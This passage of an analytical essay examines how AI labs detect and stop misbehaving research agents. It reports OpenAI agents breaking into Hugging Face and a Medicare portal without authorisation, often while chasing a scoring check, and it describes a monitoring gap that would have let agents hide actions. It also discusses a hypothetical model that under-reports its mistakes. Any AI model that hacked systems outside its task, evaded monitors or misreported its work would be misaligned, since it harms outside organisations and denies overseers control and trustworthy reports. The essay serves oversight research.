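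After the tests resumed, the agents had unauthorised internet access for about three days before they broke into Hugging Face. Stopping the tests during those three days would probably have prevented the attack, as would a lasting stop in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. The failures to act are harder to blame on technology, because some staff had the relevant facts.

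Most of what outsiders know about the early warnings comes from OpenAI's own account, which is fairly frank. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent six days at the company. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins after staff decided in June not to stop the tests.

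### A breach that nobody noticed

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. Staff there found the email the next day and confirmed the portal's weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

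The harm seems to have been small. The portal held combined statistics rather than individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian government had not detected the breach either. Either organisation could have acted if it had known about the breach.

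Companies can also tell the people affected by an incident sooner after learning of it. After a Reuters story about a different incident, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour in training, testing or use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. By late October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

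### How much can happen during a delay

A delay of a week matters more when a laboratory runs more agents. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. At that scale, a week's delay would cover

30,000 × 24 × 7 ≈ 5 million agent-hours.

The table applies the same calculation to other delays:

| Time until someone acts | Where the figure comes from | Agent-hours with 30,000 agents |
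|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | OpenAI's new targets for severe alerts | 30,000 |
| 1 day | For comparison | 720,000 |
| 7 days | End of the Hugging Face attack to its identification | about 5 million |
| 54 days | Medicare breach to OpenAI's record of it | about 39 million |

These figures illustrate exposure and do not measure harm. Most of the hours would presumably be ordinary work, though a single agent can do serious damage in an hour. The longer delays come from incidents at another company that involved far fewer agents.

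There are too many agents for people to watch them all themselves. At one minute per agent-hour, reading a day's records would take 12,000 hours, a full day's work for 1,500 people. AI systems therefore have to do most of the watching, and people have to rely on them to report problems.

OpenAI describes a monitoring system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity as it produces text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning and can page staff. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as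 much computing power as the monitored models, which is substantial but manageable for a large laboratory.

The system might well have prevented the July attack. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack began. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is believable, but OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so they may do worse on the next incident.

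Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. In October, METR and Redwood published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified the repairs. Asianet Newsable reports in *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* that OpenAI, in its own tests that autumn, found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but a determined agent might still find a more difficult route.

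### Working out what an alarm means

The staff who answered the June alert traced it to a hacking test and worked out that the agents were exchanging messages. They still advised that the test could continue. Their reasoning is not public, but the mistake is easy to understand, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious activity. Someone has to distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one that has started attacking the laboratory. In July, the leaders handling the next alert did not grasp the importance of the messages, although another team had seen some of them in May.

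It would have been even harder to work out why the agents were behaving this way. Many already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but they wrongly believed the program also checked how they had found it, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check. OpenAI established this afterwards by studying the agents' written reasoning. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

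Staff cannot wait that long before deciding whether to stop. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a sensible response because it lets them pause the work without first proving that something is wrong. But many false alarms would make the rule disrupt the research. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm for every 10,000 agent-hours. With 30,000 agents, that is 72 a day, or about 2,160 a month. If there is one real incident a month, someone who dismisses every alarm will be right more than 99.9% of the time. The laboratory could raise the threshold for alarms, but it would then miss more real incidents. These numbers are invented, and severe alerts should be much rarer, but they suggest why experienced staff might dismiss a real alarm.

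OpenAI's stated goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. This would remove the delay while staff decide what to do, and people would still be in charge in the sense that they had chosen the rule. But whether a shutdown happened in a particular case would depend on the detector, so people would need to know beforehand that it works.

A laboratory can make some problems less likely by using what it already knows. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident came from those 198. A rule that stopped work on apparently impossible tasks after a reasonable effort might have prevented much of the trouble without anyone needing to interpret an alarm. In a separate post, OpenAI notes that its earlier models would stop and return to the user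 when they met such obstacles, but a newer model designed to work for long periods often kept trying, so the laboratory can no longer rely on its agents to give up.

### People can still stop the work

Once OpenAI had connected its agents with the attack, it blocked the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which staff had found only after the first shutdown. Even with the company's full attention, stopping the family took more than a week because staff first had to find every copy in use.

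The wider pauses affected research that had not caused the attack. In August, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives scores. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and other work resumed as staff moved it to more secure systems. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

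The company paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, after 11 days.

Anthropic also paused some of its work after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, which it disclosed in July and recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also paused riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By the end of August most of this training had resumed.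 OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that some high-risk tasks remained on hold until staff could review them or improve the monitoring.

Like the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra, these pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition has already made stopping impossible. Both companies gave up research time when no one had forced them to. But both paused in response to incidents, and each decided for itself when it was safe to restart. Roon, a popular commentator on AI, welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively", according to Fortune (2026).

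Developers need evidence of a problem beforehand if they are to pause research before an incident. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, but expects monitoring to become harder as models advance.

### Who pays for a pause

Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep strategic authority. The pauses support him, since people at both companies evidently could still interrupt important research. However, the most important decision in June fell to on-call staff, who advised against stopping. Senior decision-makers' strategic authority is of little use in an emergency they do not know about. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

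Even well-informed executives may have reasons to continue. Suppose a pause would cost *C*, an unstopped problem would cause harm *H*, and the chance that the problem is real is *p*. If the pause would prevent the harm, it is worth its cost when

*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

If a pause costs $200 million and the possible harm is $10 billion, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 2%. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the harm, pausing is in its own interest only when the chance is above 10%. At a 5% chance, it would carry on, although the expected harm to everyone would be more than twice the cost of stopping. If a competitor keeps working, a pause costs the company even more, because it also loses its competitive position.

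A promise to pause can help here, because a company can make it before it knows how hard it will be to keep. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It loosened this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic pointed to what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on, which is a real difficulty. The company still paused some of its training that summer, so the revision did not end its willingness to stop. But a firm pledge matters most when a company would lose a great deal by stopping, and the partial pauses that summer do not show what Anthropic would do in that situation.

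OpenAI's commitment also depends heavily on its own judgement. The company says it will respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping work on "systems we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", so the commitment takes effect only if OpenAI decides that its safeguards are insufficient. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that laboratories should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that there is no guarantee they will, given market pressure.

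### Knowing when to stop

The incidents of 2026 eventually left evidence that people could recognise. Whether an agent has permission to enter another company's systems is a question with a clear answer, and the owner may notice an intrusion even if the laboratory misses it. Drexler's outside monitoring suits this kind of problem, and better detectors and faster responses should improve it considerably.

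The fault in the cheaper model would be much harder to detect this way. The model runs experiments, selects data and writes reports, all with permission, within its budget and on the laboratory's machines. But it reports its mistakes less often than the old model did, so people who read its reports see fewer reasons to intervene. A monitor that looks for break-ins, stolen passwords or unexplained use of computing power would find nothing, even if it worked perfectly.

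Suppose the director thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has some serious fault of this kind, and that a pause is justified only above 10%. If a month without alarms is equally likely whether or not the model has the fault, her estimate should stay at 5%. She therefore carries on, and will do the same next month for the same reason. If her estimate had started above 10%, she would have stopped the model at once, and however long she watched, she would have no new reason to restart it. She can stop the model in either case, but unless she gets evidence that differs between a sound model and a faulty one, she cannot use that power to stop a faulty model while letting a sound one run.

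A developer may eventually get evidence of a problem with a model, perhaps when an engineer reruns an old experiment and finds a mistake the model left out of its report. She can then stop the model within the hour. But if the model has been selecting training data for six months, the laboratory will also have to find every later model that learned from its choices and decide which to keep.

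## Choosing what to do when people cannot check the result

Even with tests, AI checkers and monitoring, the research director doesn't know how the cheaper model will behave in situations nobody has checked. She can ask the services for a different kind of result, slow the research until people understand it, put people back into the daily work, or openly rely on an AI system's judgement. All four options have serious supporters, but each still requires her to trust something.

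### Asking only for results that people can check

A laboratory could refuse to accept any output from its AI services that a person can't verify. This works best in mathematics, where OpenAI has provided something like a full-scale trial. On 6 October 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results, and announced the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

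About 42% of the main results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs. The theorem is written as a precise formal statement and the proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, whoever or whatever wrote the code. A person doesn't have to follow the argument, only confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

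That job is small but not trivial. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, for example, so a statement that fails to exclude zero can be true or false for reasons unrelated to the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the problems. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, describes a sensible procedure. The theorem statements go in a separate folder, human experts sign off on them, and software checks each proof against the approved statement, so the experts might have to read one page instead of a hundred.

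The results without Lean proofs have had more problems. Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 are about 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, although some revisions only clarified assumptions or updated a citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found only one with a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y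 cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results that nobody has verified in Lean.

A Lean proof also covers less than it may seem to. In September, OpenAI published one with its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found differences. In one lemma, the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker.

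A school algebra example illustrates the general problem. Someone claims that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1 because it equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The claim is true but the reason is wrong, since the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate this argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. This established the theorem, but the written argument was still wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Navier–Stokes code does contain a valid solution. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds loses little, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step.

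The director could use the same method for part of her request. Suppose one routine accounts for 60% of the cost of training. She could ask the services for a faster routine, with a proof that it returns exactly the same numbers as the old one for every input. If the new routine is 1.25 times as fast, the total cost falls by

0.6 − 0.6/1.25 = 0.12, or 12%.

An otherwise identical training run then produces the same weights as before, so the model can't have lost its tendency to admit mistakes. But she wanted to save 20%, and most of the services' saving came from changing what the model learned, a change that no similar theorem would cover.

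To prove that the cheaper model serves the laboratory's goals, someone would first have to state that claim as a theorem. The theorem could specify the model's weights and the program that uses them exactly, because both are mathematical objects. But it would also have to describe the situations the model might face and define what serving the laboratory's goals means in each. Even a proof that the model admits its mistakes would need a definition of a mistake that applies to research nobody has done yet.

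Some researchers hope that AI systems will make formal guarantees practical. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) suggest that systems with a superhuman command of machine-learning theory might lead to "provably safe AI". Such systems could presumably find proofs that people can't. They would help less with deciding what to prove. If they also translated the director's wishes into a formal statement, she would have to check the translation.

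Bastounis and colleagues are pessimistic about automating this kind of translation. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. Their result concerns a method that would work for every text, so people can still state particular theorems correctly. But the director's wishes are much vaguer than mathematical prose, which is unusually precise.

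Formal guarantees suit the narrower parts of the pipeline, such as the program that decides which service may read which files. A laboratory that accepted only formally guaranteed results could not use general models built by AI systems. Its staff would also be tempted to relax the rule by counting a good benchmark score as a guarantee.

### Slowing research to the speed of human understanding

If people can't check a result yet, they can wait until they can. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which means that a framework used throughout particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Mathematicians have criticised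 labs for this sort of secrecy, but waiting until someone understands a result is easier to defend. Some people want to apply the same principle to all AI research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. One of his reasons is that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. He isn't asking companies to stop training models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

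1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check how a company trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

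Whether a delay is long enough depends on how much faster the research moves than people can study it. Suppose the pipeline produces 12 important changes a month and the staff can properly study eight. After a year they are 48 changes behind and need a six-month pause to catch up. If automation doubles the output, they fall 192 behind in a year and need a two-year pause. A single delay clears the backlog once, whereas a limit of eight changes a month prevents one. But at the higher output, that limit would block two-thirds of the changes the pipeline could produce, and the laboratory would be under heavy pressure to raise it.

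The laboratory also needs a way to decide when people understand enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) discusses one option, the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a particular setting. If the laboratory required one before each important step, whoever wanted to proceed would have to show that the step was safe enough.

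In the safety case for the cheaper model, the laboratory would need to claim that discarding the documents had not affected any behaviour it cares about. The director could refuse to continue until someone supported this claim. Her staff might train two small models, one with the documents and one without, and compare them. This could well reveal the problem if someone thought to compare how the models report their own failures. If nobody did, the staff might write a careful and persuasive safety case that was wrong.

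Most objections to pacing concern competitors. A laboratory that slows down alone can delay its progress only by the length of its lead, unless it is willing to fall behind. Suppose it is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and halves its speed. The rival catches up after 24 months, by which time the laboratory has made 12 months of progress instead of 24, a delay of one year. To delay by two years without falling behind, it would need twice the lead or an agreement with the rival.

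Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on chip exports to prevent this. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the American lead is large enough that this would not be a problem. But he also reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei expects some forms of coordination between companies to be legally difficult without government support. The embedded evaluators would help companies coordinate, because a company is more likely to slow down if someone independent can confirm that its competitors are doing the same.

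Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce some risks but wouldn't help the director, because the cheaper model would still choose training data inside the laboratory.

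Some people who want more caution also object. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's standards for itself "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a slower laboratory could still approve models it doesn't understand. Pacing helps only if it gives researchers enough time to solve the problem, and nobody knows how long it would take to learn to read a large model's goals from its weights.

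### Keeping people in the research

Pacing gives people more time to study finished work. People could also take part in the work, so that less of it needs explaining afterwards. Weston and Foerster, researchers at Meta, call this co-improvement and contrast it with self-improving AI, which they describe as an attempt to remove people from the loop as quickly as possible. In Drexler's terms, they want people to keep participating in research as well as guiding and monitoring it.

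Weston and Foerster observe that models usually improve most at the skills developers target. Developers have worked hard on programming, for example, and models have become much better at it. Weston and Foerster want similar effort to go into research collaboration, with benchmarks and training data for skills such as helping a person choose a problem, design an experiment or work out why a method failed. The goal is better research, not simply more papers. They expect mixed teams to find major new ideas sooner than autonomous systems would, because people and AI systems currently have different strengths. They also expect this approach to be safer, because people could steer the research at every step.

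Their position paper reports no experiments. It cites past breakthroughs, such as the combination of the ImageNet image collection with the AlexNet model, that took human researchers much effort and many failed attempts. These examples suggest that better research tools would be valuable, but not that mixed teams would outperform autonomous ones. Weston and Foerster also expect AI systems to overtake people in more and more respects, ending with a system that can improve itself, so their claim about speed applies only for a limited time.

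*Atria Dawn* analyses 769 task records from 56 people who developed an AI model with the help of agents. The agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. Participants judged that about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks would have been infeasible without AI, given the same scope and resources. This suggests that people working with agents can do more than people alone, although it relies on the participants' own estimates. A case study of one project can't show how agents working alone would have done. Human starting ideas did not help the agents in Anthropic's experiment on ten unwanted behaviours, which is some evidence against the claim about speed.

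There is slightly better evidence that collaboration can help people understand the work. In Shen and Tamkin's small experiment, some ways of using an assistant seemed to leave people with a much better grasp of the code than others did. Developers could plausibly train a system to encourage the ways that seemed to help.

If the laboratory had worked this way on the cheaper model, a researcher might have been present when the services proposed to discard documents that added little to benchmark scores. The researcher could have read some of them and considered what else a model might learn from them, which would have been much easier than working that out from a finished model. But nobody can take part in all 3,000 changes to the code, so someone has to decide which choices need a person. If the services decide, the laboratory must trust them to recognise the important choices.

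Working closely with AI systems may also make people less useful as a check. *Atria Dawn* notes that agents with similar assumptions may share blind spots, which is a good reason to include people who think differently. But a researcher who plans every experiment with the same agents may gradually adopt their assumptions. Once the services can work much faster without a human partner, a company in a hurry also has a reason to drop the partner or limit them to approving proposals.

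### Relying on a successor openly

People may eventually have little to contribute even as partners. Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* and Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, both from 2025, consider how developers could hand over safety research to AI systems. Developers would need to build a system that is about as good at safety research as the best human researchers, and gather enough evidence to trust it. That system could then work on making its successors safe, with far more labour than people could supply, so people wouldn't have to work out how to control a vastly superhuman system themselves.

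The handover can be gradual. People can review the research as it proceeds and intervene only when they find a problem, so their review need not delay it. They have to hand over completely only when they can no longer improve its safety or quality. The system may not need long-term goals of its own. An engineer can judge in an afternoon whether a plan for a bridge is sound without caring whether anyone builds it, and an AI service might assess a long research plan in a similar way. This fits Drexler's account of bounded services.

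The evidence could include tests, signs from the system's internal activity and a long record of work that people could check. A sceptic can object that such evidence gets weaker as systems become more capable. A superintelligent system would be better at interfering with tests and interpretability tools and at finding strategies its developers had not considered, and it would be harder to restrict. Even an honest system could combine sound results into a wrong conclusion, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes.

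One answer is to hand over the research to the least capable system that can do it, while people can still learn something from testing that system. This seems right but incomplete, because the system will then have to judge a more capable one, and it may have no better evidence than people would.

The director can estimate how confident she would need to be. Suppose that each of the next ten models has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and that human reviewers miss 60% of such faults. She should then expect 10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6 undetected faults. A trustworthy AI system might miss only 10% of faults, which gives an expected 0.1. An untrustworthy system might do as much harm as *K* undetected faults, for instance by approving only successors that share its aims. If *t* is the probability that the system is trustworthy, handing over does less expected harm when

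0.1*t* + *K*(1 − *t*) < 0.6.

| Harm from an untrustworthy system, measured in undetected faults (*K*) | How likely the system must be to be trustworthy (*t*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than about 44% |
| 10 | more than about 95% |
| 100 | more than about 99.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the decision depends on whether people could recover from a mistake. In the earlier example of a hidden goal, a perfect set of tests left the director only about 90.4% confident in the model. That would not be enough here if *K* were 10. She could look for better evidence, or she could reduce *K* by keeping the old models and data and at first letting the system decide only about small models.

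A handover of this kind does not avoid the successor-trust problem. The director has to decide whether to trust the system she relies on, and that system will later have to decide whether to trust its own successor. After a complete handover, an AI system has to preserve goals from one generation to the next, which the reply about human goals was meant to make unnecessary.

In the case of the cheaper model, the director might let the old model decide whether the new one is fit to select training data. The old model has behaved well for a year, and people have had time to study it. She would record that nobody had verified the new model's untested behaviour, why she trusted the old model's judgement, and what would make her take the decision back. A director who instead approves the new model because of a summary she can't test is also relying on an AI system's judgement, and she may have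 gathered no evidence that it deserves her trust, though this ordinary kind of approval may look less reckless.

### The four policies compared

A laboratory can combine these policies. It could require proofs for its access controls, have researchers help choose data, and hold back a general model until someone had made a convincing safety case for it. If it then let an AI system judge the remaining questions, it would be delegating less than if it had let the system judge all of them from the start.

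| Policy | Who proposes it | What people must still trust | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only checkable results | gasstationmanager, for mathematical proofs | The proof checker, and their own reading of the formal statement | The laboratory does without general models built by AI | The statement omits something important, or staff begin to count weak evidence as a check |
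| Slow research to the speed of understanding | Amodei | That researchers can solve the problem in the time available, and that competitors also slow down | Slower progress and possibly a lost lead | A competitor catches up, or people accept a persuasive but mistaken safety case |
| Keep people as research partners | Weston and Foerster | That the services bring the important choices to people and explain them accurately | Slower research once AI systems work faster alone | The partners adopt the services' assumptions or merely approve their proposals |
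| Rely on a successor openly | Carlsmith and Clymer | The successor's goals and judgement, and those of every later system it approves | Authority that people may be unable to recover | The evidence looks good but the successor is untrustworthy or mistaken |
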